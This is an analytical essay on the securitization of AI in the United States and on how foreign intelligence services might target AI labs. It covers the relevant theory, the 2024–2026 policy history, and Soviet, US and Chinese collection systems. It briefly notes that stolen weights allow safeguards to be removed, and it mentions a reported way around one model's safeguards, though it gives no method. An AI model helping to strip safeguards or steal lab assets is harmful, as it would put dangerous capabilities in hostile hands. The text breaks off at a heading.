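# Securitization of AI and foreign intelligence targeting of AI labs

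## What securitization means and what spies want from AI labs

Securitization is the political process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The term comes from the study of international relations, where scholars have applied it to terrorism, migration, disease and the environment. Since 2024, several American essayists, company leaders and officials have described advanced AI this way, and some have called for a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and the fear that China will develop it first.

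Foreign spies threaten AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. Describing AI development as a race for survival could increase spying if it convinces a rival government that the labs hold something worth stealing. It could also help protect the labs, because governments put money and staff into whatever they regard as a matter of survival. Both may be happening at once. Weighing these effects requires some terms, most of which come from political science and long predate concerns about language models.

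### The five parts of the theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School gave the standard account of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out the five parts of their account and then applies them to AI. The securitizing actor is the person or body that claims there is a threat, often a minister or an agency. The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger, traditionally a state, though it can be anything from individuals to humanity as a whole. The existential threat is the danger to that object's survival. The audience is the people who must accept the claim for it to work. The extraordinary measures are what their acceptance allows, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

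Making the claim is only a securitizing move. It turns into securitization if the audience goes along with it.

The concept of securitization draws on the idea, from the philosophy of language, that some sentences do things as well as describe them. A person who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying it. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), put "security" in the same class as placing a bet and naming a ship. An official who calls something a security problem is claiming a special right to use whatever means will block it. The official is also claiming that the problem must come first, because every other political question becomes irrelevant if the state does not survive as a sovereign unit.

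Securitization theory can't establish whether a threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that a successful securitization shows that the portrayal of a danger was persuasive, not that the danger is real. Heart disease and road accidents kill far more Americans than the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, yet no one has managed to turn either into a security issue. Describing AI as securitized therefore doesn't imply that the dangers of AGI are imaginary or that anyone invented a Chinese threat.

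### How a move fails

A US surveillance programme from the early 2000s shows all five parts in a securitizing move that failed. Mark Salter describes it in a chapter of Balzacq's *Securitization Theory* (2011). The securitizing actor was John Poindexter, a former national security adviser who ran a new office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His referent object was the United States and its way of life. The existential threat was terrorists who hid inside ordinary commerce, using the same phones, banks and schools as everyone else. The extraordinary measure he proposed was Total Information Awareness, a system that would search government and private records together, including card purchases, prescriptions and bridge tolls.

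Poindexter's case is complicated because he had more than one audience. He easily won over the Pentagon. DARPA funded the work from January 2002, and the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved it despite a review committee's doubts. After the programme became public, library, privacy and civil liberties groups campaigned against it, and in July 2003 the Senate stopped the money. The opponents agreed that terrorism was an existential threat but rejected the powers he sought.

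Salter draws from such cases a set of questions to ask about any securitizing move: whether the audience considers the issue a proper matter for politics, whether it accepts that the threat is existential, whether it accepts the proposed solution, and whether the actor gains new powers. A move can succeed on some of these and fail on others, and the answers vary with the setting because officials, scientists and the general public respond to different arguments. Guarding an AI lab takes the cooperation of both legislators and the lab's own engineers, but an argument that persuades a congressional committee may not persuade the engineers.

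An attempt at securitization can also partly fail but still move policy in the intended direction. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, asked Parliament to let police hold terrorist suspects for 90 days without charge. The House of Commons refused by 322 votes to 291, according to Dawn's *Blair suffers first defeat in Commons* (2005). But members doubled the existing limit from 14 days to 28, as The Irish Times' *Blair puts brave face on defeat of anti-terror measures* reported.

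Scholars disagree about how much has to change before the word "securitization" applies. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, the argument must gain enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate, but a government does not have to adopt any. Salter finds resonance too hard to measure and looks for a change in policy, budgets or official language. His test seems better for studying espionage against AI labs, at least on the defensive side, because a well-received speech does not by itself make a lab harder to steal from.

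### Routine, humanity and risk

Later scholars stretched the theory in several directions, and three of the additions matter for AI.

One came from the Paris School, a group of researchers around the political sociologist Didier Bigo, who put less weight on speeches and more on bureaucratic routine. Police forces, border agencies and their databases can make something a security matter through daily practice, without any announcement. Balzacq builds on this work in his opening chapter, arguing that many security problems develop with little help from rhetoric and that some grow out of practices that originally had nothing to do with security. For AI, researchers would look at visa checks, export licences and staff vetting as well as what politicians say, and a foreign observer can learn from those practices too.

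Securitization theory originally dealt mostly with the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups cast one another as friends or enemies. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) added the term "macrosecuritization" for cases above that level, in which many smaller security claims are grouped under one global threat and the referent object can be all of humanity. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are of this type.

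National and global security claims can coexist, but they tend to pull policy in different directions. Claims on behalf of one nation favour power and defence, while claims on behalf of humanity favour mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. His dissertation abstract, reproduced on the page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, names consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the central factor. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on Sears to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential 2024 essay on the race to AGI. It argues that once an issue becomes one of national security, joint action to protect humanity usually fails, and what states do instead often makes the danger worse.

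Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and riskification* distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. People who see an issue as a threat try to fend it off, and can justify secrecy and unconstrained action as necessary for survival. If they see it as a risk, they manage it over a long period through precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh the issue against other goods and accept trade-offs.

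Suppose an AI model could help its users break into power stations. An official using a threat framing asks which enemy will have such a model and how to get ahead of them, while one using a risk framing asks what makes power stations vulnerable and what tests a developer should run before release. Both framings can rest on the same facts about the model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both kinds of language in US government documents. Hawkish threat framing matters most for espionage. It describes AI as a contest that a country must win against a named rival, with survival or dominance at stake.

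### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver thought it was a mistake to assume that more security is better. He recommended desecuritization, which means moving an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics, and his slogan for it was "less security, more politics!" His model was Cold War Europe, where communist governments in the East treated contact with the West as a danger to the state, which gave them a pretext to repress it. Western governments that wanted change therefore tried to calm those fears so that the two sides could negotiate about human rights and trade.

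Wæver also had more general objections to the security label. Those in power decide when it applies and can use it to take control of an issue. It favours centralized state responses, whether or not these suit the problem, and encourages people to look for the source of the trouble abroad. Wæver worked through these objections for environmental damage, much of which has domestic causes. He acknowledged the label's appeal, quoting Buzan, who saw in national security "an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". The label will tempt anyone who wants money and urgency for a neglected problem.

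Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, reports that critics of this preference see it as technical and managerial, with no real ethics behind it. She answers that choosing between the security agenda and open debate is itself a political decision, for which people bear responsibility. She adds that a government cannot desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people talking about threats.

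Most of Wæver's worries about treating the environment as a security issue carry over to AI, but espionage against labs is much closer to the classic security problem than pollution is. He held that security has traditionally been about one will trying to override another. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas a foreign service that sets out to rob a company acts deliberately. One can consistently want most AI policy kept in ordinary politics and still treat the theft of a model as a job for counterintelligence.

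The main criticism of securitization theory is that it overstates what words alone can do. Stritzel (2007) finds internal tensions and vagueness in how the Copenhagen School relates the speech, the speaker and the audience. One tension is between Wæver's 1995 claim that something is a security problem, by definition, when elites declare it to be one, and the 1998 book, which makes success depend on an audience. Balzacq objects that the speech-act version treats security like a wedding, where saying the right words in the right order is enough. He sees a securitizing move as an attempt at persuasion whose success depends on the circumstances, what the audience already believes and how much power each side has.

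Vuori defends Wæver's version. He argues that one can take context seriously without giving up speech-act theory or turning it into an account of social causes, by studying how security speech changes the context in which people then act. He also wants the theory to retain its concern with speakers' responsibility. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of what speakers do, but Balzacq's version is more useful for the causal question of how much theft a speech causes or prevents.

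### What a foreign service could take

The most obvious target in an AI lab is the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the files containing them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. The stolen copy won't include the lab's later improvements, so if progress is fast, it will lose much of its value within a year or two.

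Training methods stay useful longer and are harder to guard. They include how a lab selects its data, which settings keep a large training run stable, and which ideas it tried and dropped. Some of this information fits in a short document. A rival with its own chips and engineers can use these methods to build better models and keep improving them.

Much of a lab's knowledge is never written down. Staff know from experience why a training run is going wrong or which published result does not hold up. A foreign intelligence service can try to recruit or pressure them, and a foreign company can offer them a job, which is usually legal. Outsiders cannot always tell the two apart.

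Spies also want to know a lab's plans, including when it expects its next model, how many chips it has ordered, what it has agreed with its own government and how worried its leaders are in private. This information helps a foreign government judge whether public talk about a decisive lead is sincere, though it doesn't help anyone train a model. Hawkish statements may therefore raise the value of this kind of information in particular.

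Intelligence services also want unpublished software flaws. Labs use their models to search software for security flaws, and until the software's makers fix a flaw, an attacker can use its details to break in. The intelligence service itself would probably be the one to use them. Services wanted such flaws long before AI, and speeches about AGI probably don't make them want flaws much more.

Some losses don't require a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. This may require only a customer's access, so stronger security around the weights does not prevent it.

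An intelligence service cannot pursue everything it wants, so it gives each subject a collection priority, a rank that determines how many people and how much money and time it will commit, and how much risk it will take. A service that ranks AI labs low might assign an analyst to read their published papers, while one that ranks them high mightredirect resources from another target to a team of hackers and a patient effort to place or recruit an insider. Whether spies go after the valuable things labs hold therefore depends on this ranking, which each service sets in its own way.

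### Two effects of the same words

Hawkish framing may change how hard a rival tries to steal, because it reveals something about the value of the technology or the speaker's intentions (the signalling effect). It may also change how well the labs are protected, because it brings defenders attention, money and authority (the mobilization effect). The chance of a successful theft rises with the attacker's effort and falls with the defender's, so the framing could leave labs safer or more exposed, depending on whose effort grows more and whose grows sooner.

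Securitization theory explains mobilization well but explains little about signalling. The audience in its case studies is nearly always domestic, such as a parliament, a ministry or the public. Nobody asks a foreign intelligence service to consent to the extraordinary measures, but it can read the speech. The nearest idea in the literature is in *The Securitization Dilemma* (Van Rythoven, 2020), which argues that people who make security claims act under uncertainty, can cause perverse results, and are responsible for unforeseen effects as well as intended ones. One such perverse result would be more theft from the companies a speaker wanted to protect.

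Either effect could be close to zero. If a rival already ranked AI labs among its top targets before the speeches began, it had little to learn from them. If the speeches lead to subsidies and slogans but no better security, they have not produced any meaningful mobilization. More capable models would probably also attract both more rhetoric and more attempts at theft, even if neither influenced the other. A rise in espionage after a rise in rhetoric is therefore weak evidence by itself that the rhetoric caused it.

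The two effects also depend on different parts of the theory, because mobilization needs a domestic audience that accepts the claim and then pays for something, while signalling needs only a speaker whom the rival takes seriously. A securitizing move that fails at home can therefore still send a signal abroad. That is the worst outcome for a lab, because the rival has heard that the weights are very valuable and Congress has not funded their protection.

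## How frontier AI was framed as a security matter in the United States

The best-known American arguments for treating advanced AI as a contest with China appeared within six months in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages, in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote *Who will control the future of AI?* for The Washington Post in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a new Manhattan Project in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* of its 2024 annual report. Each made a securitizing move, but they differed on what was in danger and what they asked for.

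| Speaker | Threat | Referent object | Audience | Measure demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | China reaches superintelligence first, perhaps by theft | The free world, with the United States at its head | AI researchers, investors and security officials | Far stricter lab security, then a government AGI project |
| Altman, July 2024 | Authoritarian states use AI to entrench and spread their power | A democratic order under US leadership | Washington policymakers | Lab security, data centres and power, export policy, global norms |
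| Amodei, October 2024 | Autocracies gain the upper hand through powerful AI | Democracy | General readers and democratic governments | A coalition of democracies that keeps the lead and denies rivals chips |
| USCC, November 2024 | China takes the lead and tips the balance of power | US economic and military leadership | Congress | A programme to acquire AGI, with top defence priority |

### Three essays from inside the industry

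Aschenbrenner argued that if computing power kept growing and training methods kept improving as they had for earlier models, labs could plausibly have AGI by 2027. He expected them to then run millions of copies of it as AI researchers, which might do a decade's work in a year and produce superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. He thought a lead of even a few months could then decide a war, putting "the free world's very survival" at stake.

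Aschenbrenner's argument centered on theft. He thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them and wipe out the American lead. He wanted much tighter security at once, and he expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and move the core researchers into a secure facility. He held no office and could only try to persuade officials.

Altman presented his readers with a choice between only two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to strengthen their hold on power. His first demand was to protect model weights and training data from hackers. The others concerned data centres, power supply and rules for exporting AI.

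Two months later he published *The Intelligence Age* on his own website and barely mentioned the rival. He warned instead that a shortage of computing power would make AI something that wars are fought over and mostly rich people can use. His remedy, more chips and energy, was much the same as before.

Most of Amodei's essay is about medicine, poverty and other things that AI could improve, but its section on peace and government makes a security argument. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same equipment. It would bring other countries in by using the resulting military superiority as pressure and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive. He was more pointed in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*,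 he argued that chip controls might decide whether the United States alone or both the United States and China had the most powerful AI.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

Congress set up the commission to recommend laws, which gave it more standing than any essayist. MeriTalk reported that the commission put AGI first among its 32 recommendations, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology. Specifically, it recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defense secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating.

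DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A chipmaker with a DX order must fill it before commercial orders and lower-rated government orders. The government reserves the rating for a small number of programmes, mostly major weapons.

Neither action would require anyone to protect model weights. In the chapter's recommendations, the commission mentioned corporate espionage only once, in a proposal to keep China-based investors off the boards of American technology start-ups. The commission therefore publicly presented AGI as worth a wartime effort without asking for the security of the original Manhattan Project.

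The evidence for a race was thin. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report on the day of its release and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found basic mistakes, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. He objected to the commission's definition of AGI as well, since it described AGI both as at least equal to people in every domain and as surpassing the best of them at every task. This inconsistency left the goal of the proposed project unclear.

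Dean Ball, a policy writer, came to a similar view in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*. The recommendation read to him "like an insertion rather than an integral part of the report". The commission's key findings support this view. In them, the commission does not mention AGI, places the United States ahead in AI models, computing power and advanced chips, and credits China with "mixed success" in the field.

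Lovely claimed only that the commission had failed to show that China had an AGI programme, not that none existed. A secret programme might leave little trace in public documents, and Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, made a similar argument to Axios in February 2025. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. He thought everyone was heading towards AGI, and he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, then the vice-chair, worried most about being "complacent and asleep at the switch".

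Kuiken's reasoning is a fair case for being prepared but a weak one for this project, because an argument that assumes the rival's progress can justify almost any programme, and no finding about China could count against it. Later testimony also supports Lovely. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He said they wanted to put AI to use and were working on everything from chips to applications.

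The commission soon turned to other proposals. Its main proposal in 2025 was a single federal body for export controls and sanctions, and a second priority, on AI and other advanced technology, was in a classified annex, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The big public programme it wanted that year was for quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

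By 2026 the USCC was concerned with how widely China used and spread AI. Its March working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), repeats the old definition of AGI but concentrates on open models and factory data, which could give China an advantage even if controls on training chips work. In August, Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, 2026).

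The commission's annual report of November 2026 has 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes those on AI, none of which is for a programme to build AGI. The commission wants Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, to undergo independent security checks and receive time-limited permits before anyone uses them in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China won't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

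### From words to policy

The White House soon adopted the language of a race. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race", and opened it by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Ball, who had criticised the commission's recommendation, was its main author. Most of the plan's proposals were ordinary industrial policy, such as faster permits for data centres, fewer federal rules and more exports of American AI to allies.

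In November 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train models that would speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. It adopted little of the commission's proposal beyond the Manhattan Project analogy. It did not aim to build AGI, and it provided no new money, which only Congress can do.

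The government took its most exceptional measures in June 2026, though a race with China was not the immediate reason. Trump first signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. About two weeks later, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces the decision to a reported warning from Amazon's chief executive about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amodei had refused a request to withdraw the models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it cut off public access everywhere.

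The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, reserving the right to reconsider. At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted American customers. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic. One House Democrat, Lori Trahan, described the government's approach as "No law. No process. No oversight." That approach comes closer to the textbook idea of securitization than anything that followed from the 2024 essays. It also slowed two American labs, which makes little sense if the only goal is to win a race.

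Officials kept making nuclear comparisons. CIA Director John Ratcliffe described the newest models' abilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons" when he announced that his agency would buy technology faster.

Policy towards China was much less consistent. According to a Reuters report cited by Lau and colleagues, by June 2026 the Commerce Department had added no companies to its trade blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Officials had approved over 100 companies for listing, including DeepSeek, but they remained off the list, reportedly because a senior official wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The department did issue a rule in November on remote access to what it calls American "super intelligence" technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). In December, Reva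 Goujon and Ben Reynolds wrote in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* that US controls could still move towards either deal-making with China or strict enforcement, though they judged a middle path more likely than either.

Trump's statements on AI shifted over the autumn. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 18 November, the day the commission published its report, he arrived in Shenzhen. The next day he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the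 United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These statements are more consistent than they seem. The word "hoax" referred to the danger to humanity, which falls under macrosecuritization. Trump never stopped treating AI as a contest between nations, and he still judged how much regulation the country could accept by comparing it with China.

Congress has not funded a government AGI project, and there is no public sign of a DX rating for AI. The researchers still work for private companies. The government has adopted the language of the race, eased the terms for building data centres, started a science programme that came with a famous comparison, and set up a task force under the intelligence director. For a few weeks, it also directly controlled who could use particular models. By Salter's test, the 2024 moves changed official language but only partly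 affected policy and budgets.

Congress seems willing to accept that the threat is real. At a hearing in June 2026, lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI (Lucy Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). In November the chairmen of two House committees made a new securitizing move about a different danger, Chinese open-weight models. In a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which cost billions of dollars to remove. They want an American alternative, a record of which Chinese models are running where, and penalties for extracting abilities from American models.

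### What a count of the language found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how American institutions talk about AI. They collected 25 speech acts, which here include reports, executive orders, expert statements and articles from CNN and The New York Times. They then tagged passages with 30 codes, labels such as "adversary" or "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

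"Security" was the most common term, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat". "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, but only seven times with "threat" and once with "adversary". "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

The framing of AI varied by speaker. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the codes concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% concerned militarization and 20.32% concerned regulation. The commission also referred to China 696 times. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report for lawmakers, 43.7% of the codes concerned militarization. Two of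 the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, used no security language of either kind.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference is mainly institutional, because bodies with a defence mandate tend to look for enemies, while administrative bodies tend to look for rules. They also considered whether the party in power explains it, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they had too few documents to tell.

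Scientists and technical groups mostly wrote about dangers to all of humanity. *Situational Awareness* was an exception. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based securitization on behalf of a nation.

The sample is small, and a long report adds far more to the totals than a one-sentence statement. The sample also ends before Trump's second term, when the White House itself adopted the race language. The finding about institutions will probably hold up better than the overall ratio of risk to threat, but neither can show whether anyone was convinced.

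### Whether the public accepts it

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported an early experiment on this framing in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, randomly assigning them to four groups. One group read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, another read about the risk that an arms race could lead to war, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and the fourth was a control group. All participants then rated their agreement with two statements, one in favor of investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and the other in favor of cooperating with China to avoid an arms race.

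On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The nationalist message made little difference. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment by about a quarter. This was a single test of short messages, run before most people had used a chatbot, so it can't show how Americans respond to years of speeches. But it suggests that hawkish framing influences the public less than its critics fear, possibly because many people already partly agreed with it.

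More recent polls ask about the trade-off directly, and two groups with opposed aims got similar answers. Gallup surveyed Americans in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that campaigns for US technological leadership. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the opposite side, found in autumn 2025 that only about 5% supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI.

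In Salter's terms, the public seems to regard AI as a proper matter for government but rejects the solution that many hawks propose. Officials could still act, because none of the measures of 2025 and 2026 needed a public vote.

### Why the speakers say it

Critics say people use this language because they believe it, want public money, or want lighter regulation. A speaker can have all three motives, and the evidence for them varies by speaker.

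Aschenbrenner perhaps has the best claim to sincerity. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had warned OpenAI's board about weak security against foreign theft, and that this contributed to his dismissal that spring. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason. He also had money at stake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that he founded an AI investment firm, so his views "may be influenced by his professional interests". He could have invested in what he sincerely predicted, but once invested, he profits if others come to share the prediction.

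Subsidy is most plausible as a motive where the measure demanded is a contract. Kuiken said the AGI project would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies", as the Apollo programme had worked through contracts with industry. Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon. In the same month as the commission's report, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned of a "compute gap", echoing the "missile gap" that hawks wrongly believed in during the late 1950s. Altman's two essays also fit this reading, because he describes the danger differently in each but proposes almost the same remedy.

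OpenAI has also used the race with China to argue for lighter regulation. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, it asked for federal protection from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. It warned that without access to that material, the race would effectively be over. Anthropic fits this pattern less well. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing by outside bodies and a government power to block dangerous releases. He has long supported chip controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but compulsory testing would bind Anthropic as well.

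The speakers could not control how the government used their argument. Wæver had warned that those in power decide when the security label applies. In June 2026 the government applied it to the labs of the two chief executives who had written the essays. In a leaked memo, Altman called the controlled release of GPT-5.6 a departure from his company's "preferred" method.

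## How foreign intelligence services choose what to collect

An American speech about AI leads to more theft only if it changes what a foreign official asks for, or how much a foreign service will spend to get it. Large services follow a similar cycle. Policymakers or companies say what they need, and staff record each need as a requirement and rank it against others. Officers and hackers then try to collect the material, and whoever asked for it grades the result.

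Most governments keep secret how they choose what intelligence to collect. The best-documented case is the Soviet Union's collection of Western technology, because the United States and its allies obtained detailed inside information about it. The main public account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It first appeared without an author's name, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that his agency had written it. The report was partly an argument for protecting Western technology better, so whoever wrote it had a reason to stress Soviet successes.

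### The Soviet shopping lists

The Soviet Union chose what to collect through the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials, VPK. Its members were the heads of the main arms-producing ministries. Weapons designers in 12 industries asked for Western documents and equipment, and the VPK turned their requests into lists of requirements.

In the mid-1970s, for example, the Ministry of the Radio Industry wanted technical documents on the IBM 370 computer, which Soviet engineers were using as the model for their own machine. The VPK listed the versions the ministry needed to know about, named IBM as the source, and gave the job to the KGB. Some requirements also named the person who had the document.

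The VPK also set priorities and budgets. When three ministries jointly asked for parts and documents for a cruise missile's computer memory, the VPK marked the request "most critical", apparently because Soviet designers were working on long-range cruise missiles and had trouble making reliable memory. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. It allotted more than 50,000 roubles for documents on the US space shuttle's control system, more than 200,000 for research on American missile defence, and more than 1.25 million for a Mark 46 torpedo.

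It then divided the work among the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU, and at least four other bodies, including the trade ministry and the Academy of Sciences. East European services also did some of the work. The KGB's science directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom had to collect scientific information. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee for Science and Technology called in the intelligence services when it could not get something openly or legally.

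About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified. The VPK identified at least 35 scientific conferences as possible sources, and Soviet space engineers relied heavily on NASA's unclassified studies. But the KGB, the GRU and their East European partners met 60 to 70% of the more than 3,500 requirements that Soviet collectors fully met between 1976 and 1980, and about 90% of the small share that Soviet officials judged most significant.

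The ministries evaluated what they received, and each year the VPK reported the totals to the Soviet leadership and the collectors' headquarters, including how many requirements had been met at each priority and how many roubles the material had saved. The aviation and radar industries credited documents on the American F-18 fighter with saving about five years of development. Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings, although the American analysts thought the programme's estimates were conservative. Military researchers used only about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents collected.

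Collectors met about a third of the requirements in a typical year, and the rest stayed on the list. The list still grew by about 15% a year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the growth as a sign that the collectors' success had raised their customers' expectations.

### How the United States ranks its targets

American priorities are broader and are set at a higher level. NSA's *REMINDER* (2003), a leaked staff notice, announced a new National Intelligence Priorities Framework. It described a matrix that links each intelligence issue to particular countries or organisations and gives each combination a priority from 1 to 5. For example, missile development might be paired with North Korea.

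Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive, the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, the president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and heads of intelligence agencies contribute their own needs, and a senior expert on each topic recommends priorities. The director of national intelligence can change the priorities at any time to deal with an emerging issue. Ratcliffe, then the director, signed a revised version of the directive in January 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*.

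Agencies attach the framework's codes to their collection requirements, use its priorities when they plan budgets, and are evaluated against them. The director reports to the president every year on how well the agencies have responded. Officials must also weigh the value of the intelligence against the damage that would result if a priority became public.

Soviet requirements mostly started with an engineer who had a particular problem, while the top American priorities start with a few people who follow world politics. A foreign leader's speech could probably change the American ranking faster. It could also have changed the Soviet lists, but only after someone turned it into a request for a particular document or machine.

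### What outsiders know of Chinese tasking

China has an overt programme that resembles the first half of the Soviet system. Staff of its science ministry talk to Chinese companies and track their technical bottlenecks. The ministry's "science and technology diplomats", posted in 52 countries, look for foreign breakthroughs and investments that might help. Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) analysed 642 of these diplomats' reports from 2015 to 2020 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to learn which technologies China most wanted and from which countries. The diplomats are brokers rather than spies, and their reports don't show what the ministry does when legal routes fail.

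Far less is public about secret collection. China's main civilian service, the Ministry of State Security, has a central office and many provincial and local ones. In 2016 a witness told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that only a few provincial departments routinely collected on the United States, while the others mostly took opportunities that came through their territory. Reforms that began around that time gave the central ministry control over local bureaus' staff and budgets, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical*, which makes it easier for Beijing to direct them. But much Chinese intelligence collection happens without the ministry's direction, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

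Intelligence services can also buy what hackers have already stolen. In a case against the Chinese hacking company i-Soon, the Justice Department alleged that the company sometimes broke into computers at the request of state security or the police, and at other times chose its own victims and tried to sell what it stole. It allegedly had at least 43 bureaus as customers and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. The Record reported that prosecutors described two other hackers as working for profit and selling to various customers, only some of them linked to the Chinese state.

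China seems to have at least two ways of choosing targets. Beijing can set a requirement and pass it down, or a contractor can guess what a bureau will buy, with no ranking of targets to guide it. No public document shows where AI labs rank among Beijing's requirements.

### Where foreign speeches could enter

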